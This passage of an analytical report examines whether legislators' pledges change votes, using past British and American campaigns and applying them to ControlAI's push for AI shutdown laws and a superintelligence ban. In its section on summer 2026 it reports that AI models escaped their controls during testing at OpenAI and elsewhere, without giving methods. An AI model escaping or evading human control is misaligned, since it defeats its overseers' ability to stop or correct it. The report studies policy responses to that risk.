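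Researchers can sometimes use events that are effectively random, as Gao and Huang did with narrow election defeats. To study pledges this way, they would need an event that affected whether some legislators signed but had no other connection with their opinions, such as a cancelled train on the day of a signing event. It would have to affect a great many legislators to be useful.

Without such evidence, campaigners have to reason from individual campaigns. Six of the best known show where promises stalled or went through. Two of the six ended in the measure the campaigners wanted, but that is not a general success rate, since people remember these campaigns because something dramatic happened.

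### The tuition-fee pledge

Before the 2010 British general election, the National Union of Students asked candidates to promise to vote against any increase in university fees in the next parliament and to press for a fairer alternative. The promise was very easy to check. All 57 Liberal Democrats who won seats had signed it, including their leader, Nick Clegg.

The election left no party with a majority, and the Liberal Democrats joined a coalition with the Conservatives, who had made no such promise. Two months before polling day, a private memo for the Liberal Democrats' negotiating team had suggested that they should not fight for their policy on fees in a hung parliament. The coalition agreement allowed Liberal Democrat MPs only to abstain if they disliked the government's plans, and even abstaining would have broken a pledge to vote against.

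On 9 December 2010 the Commons voted by 323 to 302 to let English universities charge up to £9,000 a year, nearly three times the old limit. Of the Liberal Democrat MPs, 21 kept their pledge and voted against the increase, eight did not vote, and the rest supported it. Two of the 21 resigned as ministerial aides before the vote.

| How the 57 Liberal Democrats might have voted | For the increase | Against | Result |
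|---|---|---|---|
| As they did | 323 | 302 | Passed by 21 |
| All abstaining, as the coalition agreement allowed | About 295 | 281 | Passed by about 14 |
| All keeping the pledge | About 295 | 338 | Defeated by about 43 |

The MPs who had signed the pledge could have stopped the increase in tuition fees by voting against it, but the coalition agreement allowed Liberal Democrats only to abstain, which was not enough. Trouble was predictable from the general research on promises, because the Liberal Democrats were the junior partner and the Conservatives had not made a similar pledge. It also didn't help that Vince Cable, a Liberal Democrat, ran the department responsible for universities, so he had to defend the government's policy.

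The Liberal Democrats' share of the vote fell from 23% in 2010 to 8% in 2015, and the party kept only eight seats. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to its broken pledge on tuition fees, because many of its supporters disliked the party governing with the Conservatives, and its poll ratings had slumped well before the vote on fees. Voters also did little to distinguish MPs who had kept the pledge from those who had broken it. Of the eight MPs who held their seats, four had voted against the increase and four had voted for it, while most of the 21 who kept the pledge were no longer in Parliament. An MP deciding whether to defy the whip over AI could reasonably conclude that their party's reputation matters more than their own record.

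### The nuclear freeze

The American nuclear freeze campaign, one of the largest protest movements in the country's history, called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In autumn 1982, voters supported a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. On 4 May 1983, the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149.

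Twenty days later, the House voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten nuclear warheads. The House has 435 members, so at least 82 of them must have voted for both measures.

Members who supported both the freeze resolution and the MX missile could defend themselves because the resolution did not mention the MX. It called for a mutual and verifiable freeze, so the president first had to negotiate one with Moscow. Until then, a member could argue that building the missile would give the Soviet Union a reason to negotiate. A commission appointed by President Reagan had just recommended the MX alongside arms control, as one package, which gave moderate Democrats a respectable way to support both. Amendments had loosened the resolution further, and under one of them the freeze would lapse if weapons reductions did not follow.

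The Republican-controlled Senate shelved the resolution that October, so the campaign would have failed even if every supporter in the House had also opposed the MX. But only the missile vote committed money, and the House could have made a difference to that by itself. The campaign had concentrated on the wording of a general request and left members free to decide what it implied for the next weapon they voted on. ControlAI's Canadian statement also asks a government to negotiate, and it leaves its signers just as free to vote as they like on any bill that speeds up AI development in the meantime.

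The movement had some success. Congress later limited the MX to 50 missiles, half the number Reagan wanted. Doubts about the missile's cost and its ability to survive a Soviet attack also contributed to that decision.

### Australia and the nuclear ban treaty

Since 2017 the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons has asked legislators worldwide to sign a pledge to work to have their countries sign and ratify the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Australia looked like one of the campaign's best prospects among America's allies. Anthony Albanese, a senior Labor politician, signed the pledge, and in 2018 he persuaded Labor's national conference to commit a future Labor government to joining the treaty.

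Albanese became prime minister in May 2022. Australia soon switched from voting against the treaty at the United Nations to abstaining, and it sent observers to meetings of the treaty's members. Australia had still not signed the treaty when Albanese won a second term three years later.

This time the person who had made the promise had the most power to keep it, and no whip or coalition partner stood in the way. But Australia relies on American nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and the American embassy in Canberra warned publicly that the treaty would not allow this. Australia had also agreed to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. A prime minister has to consider Washington's reaction much more than a backbencher does when signing a disarmament pledge.

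The wording allowed Albanese to wait, because a signer who promises to "work for" a treaty can do so indefinitely. Labor's own commitment had conditions, including that the party would take account of the need for universal support. Since every nuclear-armed state rejects the treaty, a government that wants to delay can cite that condition for decades. Exceptions in a pledge make sense only if they can expire. A similar condition in an AI pledge, such as waiting until the United States and China had agreed to a ban, would excuse a signer from acting in exactly the situation where campaigners wanted smaller countries to lead.

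Australian ministers decide whether to sign a treaty, so Parliament did not have to vote on it, and the other Labor politicians who had signed the pledge never had to choose publicly between it and their prime minister. Campaigners could have asked them to withhold support for something that did come to a vote, but the pledge did not require this and few MPs would have agreed.

### The Climate and Nature Bill

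Zero Hour's supporters, unlike those in Australia, had a bill to vote for. It would have set legal duties to cut emissions in line with international climate goals and to reverse the decline of nature. According to lgonza and the co-author, 192 MPs and 54 peers have backed it since 2020. In 2024 one supporter, the Liberal Democrat MP Roz Savage, came third in the annual ballot that gives backbenchers time for their own bills, so the bill got a debate on 24 January 2025.

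The debate ended without a vote on the bill. Ministers opposed it as drafted, and Labour whips were pressing their MPs not to support it. Savage, who had been negotiating with ministers, accepted further talks instead of forcing a vote that the bill seemed likely to lose. The House voted 120 to 7 to adjourn the debate until July, and by then other bills were ahead of it in the queue.

On paper, Zero Hour had enough supporters to force a vote. Under Commons rules, 100 MPs can end debate on a private member's bill and get a vote on it if they outnumber those against, and Zero Hour's list had nearly twice that many. But MPs usually spend Fridays in their constituencies, and an MP who promised to support a bill has not obviously broken that promise by staying at home or by voting to continue the debate another day. Because the debate was adjourned, Labour supporters did not have to choose between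 their pledge and their party, and Zero Hour got no record of which of them would have chosen the bill.

The talks seem to have won a small concession from the government. In July 2025 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, gave MPs what was meant to be the first of several annual statements on the state of the climate and nature. The statement put no new target into law.

A campaign can at least improve its chances of getting a debate by having more supportive MPs enter the ballot. The first seven names drawn normally get a full debate. If 450 MPs entered, including all 44 on ControlAI's list, and each of the 44 was willing to take up an AI bill, the chance of at least one placing in the top seven would be about even, though any who did would then face the same whips as Savage.

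In the US House of Representatives, signatures can themselves force a vote. When a committee has sat on a bill for 30 legislative days, members may sign a discharge petition, and once a majority of 218 have signed, the leadership can no longer keep the bill in committee. Of 16,036 such signatures that researchers examined, members withdrew only 44, or 0.27%. Party leaders notice and resent these signatures, which is probably why members who aren't serious don't sign. Campaigners for an American AI bill would learn more from 50 names on a discharge petition than from several hundred on an open letter.

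### The Big Ask and the Climate Change Act

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask campaign in May 2005 with help from Radiohead's Thom Yorke. The campaign wanted a law forcing the British government to cut carbon emissions by 3% every year. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined a wider climate coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the House, signed the early day motion. The government announced a climate bill in the Queen's Speech 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in November 2008.

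By the bill's final stage, almost nobody in the Commons wanted to be seen opposing it, and MPs approved it by 463 votes to 3. A margin that large makes it unlikely that any single MP's signature decided the outcome. If signing the motion mattered, it did so much earlier, by showing ministers that a bill would pass easily and showing the opposition that the subject was popular.

Other pressures also favoured a climate bill. David Cameron became leader of the Conservatives in December 2005 and made the environment central to his attempt to modernise the party. He travelled to the Arctic to look at a melting glacier, and by September 2006 he had joined Friends of the Earth in demanding a climate bill. Labour did not want to be outdone on an issue it regarded as its own. In October 2006, the economist Nicholas Stern's review for the Treasury argued that acting on climate change would cost far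 less than failing to act. The Liberal Democrats were already in favour, so all three main parties were competing in the same direction, and each could support the bill without defying anybody.

There is still a good case that the campaign influenced what the parties competed over. Climate change was a familiar issue in 2005, but no country had a law of this kind. Friends of the Earth had drafted one, which MPs from the three parties then presented to the Commons. Without that draft, Cameron might have chosen another way to look green. The government replaced the draft's annual targets with five-year carbon budgets, though it later raised the 2050 target from a 60% cut to 80%.

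The easy request could attract most of the House, including government backbenchers who would have hesitated to back a rebel bill. The signatures were weak commitments, but they seem to have been enough because ministers were looking for a reason to act. Zero Hour asked for more and got firmer support from fewer MPs, at a time when ministers wanted to refuse.

### The People's Pledge and the EU referendum

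The People's Pledge, launched in March 2011, asked voters to promise to use their votes to help secure a referendum on membership of the European Union, and asked MPs to say whether they would support one. John Mills, a businessman and Labour donor, chaired the campaign, which recruited from both left and right. It organised unofficial local ballots in some constituencies to show MPs what voters there wanted.

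It lost its first big test in October 2011, when the Commons voted 483 to 111 against a motion calling for a referendum. But the 111 included the 81 Conservative rebels, too many for a Conservative prime minister to ignore. In January 2013 Cameron promised to hold a referendum if the Conservatives won the next election. They won a majority in May 2015, and a month later the Commons backed the referendum bill by 544 votes to 53.

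Eighty-seven MPs signed the pledge and 544 later voted for the bill, but most of the pressures behind that vote predated the campaign. A YouGov poll taken before the launch found 61% of the public in favour of a referendum, and much of the press was sympathetic. Conservative MPs had been rebelling over Europe for 20 years. The eurozone's debt crisis then made membership look less attractive, and the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted to leave, took votes from the Conservatives and came first in the 2014 European elections. Cameron would have had good reason to fear losing seats to UKIP even if no MP had signed the pledge.

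The signatures may have made rebellion easier by showing Eurosceptic MPs how many colleagues agreed with them, but they didn't secure parliamentary time for a bill. After Cameron's promise, the Conservative MP James Wharton introduced a private member's bill for a referendum. The Conservative leadership supported it and no MP voted against its second reading, but the House of Lords let it run out of time in January 2014. The referendum had to wait for a government that wanted it and didn't need another party's agreement.

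That was partly luck. Most polls before the 2015 election pointed to another hung parliament, and the Liberal Democrats might have made Cameron drop the referendum as a condition of a second coalition, just as they had dropped their own promise on fees. Donald Tusk, then president of the European Council, later said Cameron had told him he was counting on them to do so. A former aide to Cameron denied it.

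## What signatures on AI have led to so far

ControlAI's British campaign is a little over two years old. The People's Pledge was about twice that age when MPs voted for an EU referendum. ControlAI's British signatories have made speeches, sponsored an amendment and introduced a bill, but have not yet had to vote on superintelligence. American legislators have proposed tougher measures, although ControlAI publishes no list of American signatories.

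| Kind of result | Furthest point reached by early December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Debates at Westminster and hearings in Canada | A promise from a minister to legislate on superintelligence |
| Sponsorship | A British amendment and bill, and several American bills | The names of most signatories |
| Recorded votes | None on superintelligence | Any test of who would defy a whip |
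| Law | None on superintelligence | A government willing to bring in a bill |

### Debates and hearings

Many of the speeches have come from the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 peers held a debate that Lord Fairfax had secured. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records, one peer asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement against it. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans ministers had to propose an international moratorium, and thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Luciana Berger asked about superintelligence on 3 February.

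ControlAI asks its supporters to take this kind of action, and Hunt's thanks make the group's part in it unusually clear. It was also easy to do, because Hunt used a question for short debate, which ends with a minister's reply and never with a vote.

Debates also give sceptics a chance to weaken the case for urgency. After Berger's question, the Conservative peer Lord Ranger of Northwood said that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and asked what ministers were doing for small British AI firms, according to Parallel Parliament. A ControlAI co-founder, by contrast, had told Canadian MPs to expect superintelligence by 2030 or sooner.

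Some of the Lords' interest in AI has nothing to do with ControlAI. According to Parallel Parliament, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond asked the government on 4 June about the case for an AI bill covering every sector. He had been promoting such a bill since 2023, before ControlAI briefed its first MP.

The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake, another of ControlAI's signatories, secured a Commons debate on restricting superintelligent AI and seeking an international agreement to control it. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, expected it on the evening of 26 October. On 18 November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described it as upcoming, so the Commons may have postponed it. Evening debates led by one backbencher normally end without a vote.

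In Canada, the briefings contributed to committee hearings. A hearing can achieve more than a debate, because a House of Commons committee can publish recommendations and require the government to respond within 120 days. But industry witnesses can also testify, and the government can reject the recommendations.

British ministers had accepted that the subject was serious before any of the 2026 debates. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Campaigners therefore gain little when a minister repeats the point, and need ministers to say what the government will do.

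### The shutdown amendment and its sponsors

Backing Sobel's amendment to the cyber security bill (NC12) required more of MPs than giving a speech. The power it proposed was narrower than its supporters' term, "kill switch", suggests. A minister could have used it only after an AI system had caused or contributed to a security breach or failure in an important computer network, and only if the breach posed a catastrophic risk. Training a superintelligent system would not by itself have met that test.

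The amendment would have required data centre operators to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would have been an offence. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown. The High Court could have cancelled the action taken against an operator or awarded compensation.

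On 3 June, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) listed 12 sponsors: Sobel and seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, Lake and an independent, Iqbal Mohamed. At least six of them (Sobel, Lake, John McDonnell, Brian Leishman, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Sir Desmond Swayne) had signed ControlAI's statement. The public list of 44 MPs in May included no independents, so Mohamed had not signed. The other five may have signed, so between 6 and 11 of ControlAI's 44 Commons signatories (14% to 25%) sponsored the amendment.

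Only a small share of the signatories sponsored the amendment, although doing so takes a few minutes. Some Labour signatories may be ministers' aides, who would have risked their jobs by sponsoring it. But the four Green and five Scottish National Party signatories don't answer to the government whips, and none of them sponsored it. Perhaps nobody asked them, or they disliked the details. McDonnell, Leishman and Duncan-Jordan were already known as rebels, so the amendment seems to have attracted the most independent signatories.

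It also attracted people from outside the list, including Mohamed. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who was not a sponsor on 3 June, made a long speech in its favour.

### How the sponsors voted on 16 June

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June 2026 but never voted on it. Sobel told the House, "I will not be pushing it to a vote," and invited the minister to add the clause to the bill instead, according to *Commons Chamber* (2026) in Hansard, Parliament's official record.

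Narayan declined, replying that the bill already allowed the Secretary of State to give orders to regulated organisations when a compromised network threatened national security. Such an order could require an organisation "to cease using and isolate an AI model", as Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records. Narayan also agreed to meet Sobel and Ward.

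Narayan's answer was a modest gain. British courts may consult a minister's statement to Parliament when a law's wording is ambiguous, so the answer could help a future government defend an order to isolate an AI model. But the gain did not include the equipment, exercises or regular reports on superintelligence that the amendment would have required.

Sobel would have lost a vote on NC12 heavily. The most popular opposition amendment that day received 162 votes to 246. If everyone who supported it had also backed NC12, along with all 12 sponsors, NC12 would have had 171 votes to about 243. Sobel got a meeting by withdrawing NC12 and gave up no real chance of changing the law. But a vote would have shown for the first time which signatories would support AI safeguards against the whip. Roz Savage made much the same choice over the Climate and Nature Bill in 2025.

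The three votes that did take place that afternoon were not about AI safety, but they give some idea of what might have happened. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the results, and Hansard's division lists show how the 12 sponsors of NC12 voted.

| Proposal | Result | The eight Labour sponsors | The four other sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
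| A strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology | Lost, 77 to 255 | Six against, two did not vote | One for, three did not vote |
| A register of hostile foreign states | Lost, 151 to 258 | Six against, two did not vote | Three for, one did not vote |
| No sharing of data with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial | Lost, 162 to 246 | Three against, five did not vote | Three for, one did not vote |

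No Labour sponsor voted against the government. The vote on the fair-trial amendment is the most revealing, because Sobel had spoken in support of the amendment. He voted with the government on the register of hostile states at 4.21 pm, but has no recorded vote on fair trials 13 minutes later. McDonnell and Duncan-Jordan also have no recorded vote on fair trials, after voting with the government in the previous two votes. All three could have left for unrelated reasons, but they seem to have preferred staying away to rebelling.

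Other known signatories also voted with their parties. Anneliese Dodds, the former Labour minister, voted with the government all three times. The four Plaid Cymru signatories voted for all three proposals, and the four Greens voted for the two they voted on. On this evidence, a vote on NC12 would probably have produced a few Labour abstentions and very few rebels. MPs might behave differently on a subject they considered a matter of survival, but finding out would require someone to force a vote.

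In August, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, who has signed ControlAI's statement, brought the shutdown clause back in the Lords, in a version that also covers companies deploying AI systems on a large scale. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), operators and companies that failed to comply would face up to two years in prison.

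Kidron separately proposed "red lines" for certain AI products. Before offering one in Britain, a company would have to satisfy the government's AI Security Institute that the product could not evade shutdown, dangerously replicate or improve itself, or help with attacks on critical infrastructure. This is close to ControlAI's policy of making companies prove in advance that their systems will not use forbidden capabilities. Peers do not vote on amendments in Grand Committee, so this stage could not produce a voting record either, but they can force a vote when a bill returns to the full House.

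### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel then went much further. On 8 September 2026 he asked the Commons for permission to bring in a bill on artificial superintelligence (UK Parliament, 2026). ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would back a ban on superintelligence with powers to monitor and restrict the work leading to it. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would be "a threat actor in its own right", as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other.

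Commons rules allow only 12 names on a bill like this, including the MP who presents it, so the number of sponsors doesn't measure how many MPs support it. Even if all 12 were on ControlAI's list, they would be 27% of its 44 Commons signatories.

The letter sent to Andy Burnham three days later is a better guide. Its signatories, at least 70 in total, included McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland. Stan reports that they also asked Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty. The total includes both MPs and peers, and the peers could not vote on the bill unless it passed the Commons.

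On the day of Sobel's speech, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not back the bill but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. The bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule wait behind those from the private members' ballot, and if time runs out before a bill has been debated, one MP can block it by shouting "object". On 18 November, Davies's headline still described Lake's debate as the first in the Commons on regulating advanced AI, so MPs had probably not debated Sobel's bill, unless the headline was out of date.

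An MP who objects in this way does not have to give a reason, and the record does not show how other MPs would have voted. The signatories who urged Burnham to support the ban may never have to choose between the ban and their party.

### Bills in Congress

The toughest bill so far is the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A company that broke the ban could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action to dissolve it permanently. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. A new cabinet-level agency would monitor the most advanced AI systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence it found. The bill would also pause advanced AI until the agency had rules and a review system in place.

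*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence very broadly. The definition covers any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. AI companies' lawyers would say that this describes products already on sale. Supporters might not mind, since they want a pause anyway, but a legislator who had promised only to oppose superintelligence could fairly say that the bill went further than the promise.

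Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act can more credibly be called bipartisan, and it would require much less. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering a shutdown, according to the Office of Congressman Lieu. Like Sobel's amendment, the bill is based on the assumption that companies will keep building powerful systems, and it gives the government a way to stop one that gets out of hand.

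Neither American bill appears to have reached a vote in either chamber. In a related vote in July 2025, the Senate removed a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. More than 200 state legislators had signed a letter against the moratorium, but many governors and state attorneys general also objected, so the letter's effect can't be isolated. When the moratorium was proposed again that autumn, Republican leaders left it out of the defence bill, partly because their own members disagreed about it. As a result, nobody had to keep the promise that Senator Markey had asked Democrats to make. A pledge can work in this way without appearing in a voting record, so both its successes and its failures are hard to prove.

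California passed a law on the most advanced AI models in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act in December. Neither law bans superintelligence, and both owed more to their persistent sponsors, Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York, than to any list of signatories.

### Labour's manifesto promise

British signatories want Labour to keep its 2024 manifesto promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which Parliament made a crime in 2025. In the King's Speech of July 2024, ministers said they would seek to establish suitable legislation for the most powerful models, but they have not introduced any.

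The government has since talked more about growth. On 16 July 2026, a minister answered a Lords question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute studies what advanced models can do, but companies have no legal duty to follow its advice.

Burnham formed his government that month, and its position is less settled. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as wanting to lead the world on AI regulation but struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover. This disagreement and the word "exploring" used in September leave room for a narrow law on national security. Such a law might satisfy ControlAI's British statement while still allowing companies to develop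 superintelligence.

Labour still has time to keep its promise, because the next election need not take place until 2029. At first it looked likely to do so, since the government had a large majority and British parties governing alone have kept most of their pledges at least in part. After more than two years and 125 signatures, the promise is no closer to becoming law than it was at the King's Speech. The signatures may have stopped ministers from quietly dropping it, but no minister has said so.

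### Campaigning and the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their controls during testing. Reports of other incidents involving Anthropic and Meta systems followed. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked September's American and British bills to growing fears of powerful systems escaping human control. We can use the dates to separate some of what ControlAI achieved from what the incidents would have prompted anyway.

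| Result | Date | ControlAI's known part | Could the incidents have prompted it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords debates | January 2026 | Supported Lord Hunt | No |
| Shutdown amendment | March to June 2026 | Helped Sobel to write it | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | None known | Yes, at least its timing |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | None known | Yes, and its sponsor cites them |
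| Sobel's bill | 8 September 2026 | Drafted it | Only its timing and reception |
| Letter to Burnham | 11 September 2026 | Published it | They may have added names |

The evidence that ControlAI made a difference is strongest in Britain. The January debates and the shutdown amendment came before the incidents, and ControlAI's draft of the bill was circulating by the spring. MPs would probably have discussed AI more in the autumn of 2026 even without the group, but it is hard to see who else would have given a backbencher a finished bill.

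Even the earlier British results were partly due to the news. The campaign had provided the text of an amendment, but the best arguments for it came from events at AI companies. In the June debate, Sobel and Ward both cited Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had not released publicly because its hacking abilities were so strong. Ward added that the Trump administration, which few regarded as keen on regulation, had just restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

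In the United States, the incidents were probably the main cause. The Kill Switch Act appeared days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began, so he did not need a briefing to take the danger seriously. Two legislators from different parties are unlikely to write a bill from scratch in a few days, which suggests that they had started earlier and the incident gave them a good moment to introduce it.

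Sanders's office told MeriTalk that the incidents made his own bill necessary. Sanders said in the announcement from his office that company leaders admitted the technology was escaping their control. He had been campaigning against the AI industry for months by then. Messages from ControlAI's American supporters may have helped persuade other members that the idea had public support, but there is no sign that Sanders or Casar acted because of them.

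The incidents do not seem to have brought ControlAI many new British signatories, since the total on its website barely changed between May and August, though ControlAI may have been slow to update the page. The frightening news did lead a few legislators to write bills.

Comparing the names on the letter to Burnham with ControlAI's May list could help settle the question. Anyone who appears only on the letter came forward during or after the summer. Many such signatories would suggest that the incidents had widened the campaign's support. If nearly all the signatories were already on the May list, the letter would show existing supporters accepting a stronger demand, and the credit would belong mainly to ControlAI's patience with them.

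The change in the government's position is even harder to attribute. In June, Narayan said that existing plans were adequate, and in September ministers were exploring new measures. Between those dates, Britain got a new prime minister and several cases of AI systems escaping control became public. Sobel had also been promised a meeting with Narayan. Any one of these might have been enough to cause the change.

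### The new Congress

Bills in the US Congress that have not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then control both chambers and choose what committees consider, which should help Casar and Sanders get a hearing for their ban. The ban still will not become law, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump can veto any that pass.

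A narrower bill has better prospects. In September the Republican senator Ted Cruz said he was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican leader, on legislation about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", Semafor reported. AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on an unpublished draft. If the bill covers only those threats, it will not address systems that escape human control.

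In the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted the Great American AI Act, which covers catastrophic risks as well as cybersecurity, jobs and research. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet of significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The draft dates from June, before OpenAI's disclosure, so Congress was moving towards some kind of AI law without being prompted by the incidents or a pledge.

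Signers of the AI Pact could face their first real test if someone proposed an amendment to either bill that made safety reviews mandatory. Voting against it would be hard to reconcile with their promise to advocate such reviews. It is unclear how many signers will be in office to vote, because nobody seems to have published a full count of those who won in November. One signer, Dan Osborn, lost the Senate race in Nebraska to Pete Ricketts, the Republican incumbent, whom Public First supported.

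## Effects beyond the signer's own vote

Dan Osborn lost his Senate race, so he won't vote on mandatory safety reviews. His signature on the AI Pact may still have influenced other people. It could have encouraged another candidate to sign, given journalists a longer list to report, or made it awkward for a rival to avoid the subject. Even a non-binding text can have these effects, and so far they may have mattered more for AI campaigns than promises to vote, which have barely been tested.

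### How one signature can lead to others

Some legislators will sign only after enough of their colleagues have. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person joins in. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them. Granovetter's main example was a riot, where each additional rioter lowers the others' chance of arrest, but the model applies to any yes-or-no choice that depends on how many others have made the same choice.

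Here is an invented example with ten legislators.

| Legislator | Names they need to see on the list first | Signs at first? | Signs after C is persuaded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 3, falling to 2 after a briefing | No | Yes |
| D | 3 | No | Yes |
| E | 4 | No | Yes |
| F | 5 | No | Yes |
| G | 6 | No | Yes |
| H | 9 | No | No |
| I | 9 | No | No |
| J | Would never sign | No | No |

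Legislator A signs alone and B follows. The list stops at two names because everybody else wants to see at least three. Then a briefing makes C slightly bolder, so two names are now enough for C. C signs, which brings in D, then E, F and G, so the campaign gains five signatures by persuading one legislator. The list stops again at seven because H and I are waiting for nine.

Granovetter's general rule is:

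share who have joined after the next round = F(share who have joined so far)

F(x) is the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. The list stops growing when F(x) equals x, which happens at 20% before C's briefing and at 70% after it.

Small differences can matter even more in a larger group. Granovetter imagined 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. All of them end up joining. If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, only one person joins. A newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

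For the same reason, it is risky to judge legislators' opinions from the length of a list. ControlAI's British list has grown more slowly since December 2025, but that doesn't prove that the remaining MPs disagree with it, since many may be waiting for a few more names. The list's rapid growth after the first ten or so signatures also doesn't prove that the later signers were deeply convinced.

The original model exaggerates how much depends on one person, because it assumes that people know their thresholds exactly and will wait forever. When Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to each person's decision in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, one missing person was much less likely to stop everyone else, and a group with nobody willing to go first sometimes got started anyway. An MP who signs on impulse after a good meeting could fill a gap that the campaign didn't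 know about.

Friends' decisions can also lead someone to join when too few people have joined overall. In Granovetter's example, someone will join once half of a crowd of 100 has joined, but only 48 have. This person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. The weighted count is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. This fits García Martínez's account of MPs who found it easier to sign after seeing trusted colleagues on the list.

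### Whether legislators really follow each other

Legislators who agree with each other also tend to be friends, so it is hard to tell influence from shared opinions. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, describes an experiment designed to address this problem. Members of an American state legislature were randomly chosen to receive staff research reports on particular bills. Most members shared an office suite with one or two others. For every ten legislators whom a report persuaded to support a bill, about eight of their officemates also came to support it, usually some weeks later.

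A second experiment had weaker results. According to Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018), having an officemate assigned to a staff briefing raised a legislator's support by 18 percentage points in a simple comparison. Adjusting for differences between the bills and between the legislators reduced the estimate to about 6 points. Briefings from an advocate raised support by about 1 point among legislators assigned to receive them and 4 points among their officemates, and neither effect was clearly different from zero. ControlAI's staff are advocates, so their briefings may have similarly small effects.

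The bills in the first experiment were about veterans' affairs, a popular subject in both parties. On more important or divisive bills, legislators seem to care who else has signed. Schilling, Matthews and Kreitzer (2023), in *Timing Their Positions*, studied when Texas legislators cosponsored more than 73,000 bills. On 133 bills that experts considered especially important, legislators tended to join later when the total number of cosponsors was larger, contrary to the study's hypothesis. They tended to join sooner when more members of their own party had joined. On everyday bills, they tended to join sooner when the bill had substantial support from both parties.

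Part of the party effect may come from members of the same party liking the same bills. But if the effect carries over to Westminster, a Conservative MP looking at the 44 MPs on ControlAI's list would mostly notice the three Conservatives. A fourth Conservative might then do more to attract other Conservatives than ten more Labour MPs would.

A signer's knowledge of the subject may also influence colleagues. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research by Christian Fong on members of Congress who joined a new committee in the middle of a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsored bills with them began voting with them more often on that committee's subjects. By this logic, Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, is a more useful signatory than a peer who has never worked on technology, at least for persuading people who already trust him.

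### A number to report

A count of signatures is easier to report than the arguments that persuaded people to sign. Hersey's article in December 2025 and Stan's in September 2026 both had the number of lawmakers in the headline. The count gave journalists something new to write about when warnings about AI were already familiar. Stan's article also reported the government's refusal to support Sobel's bill, so the letter to Burnham helped put ministers' position on record.

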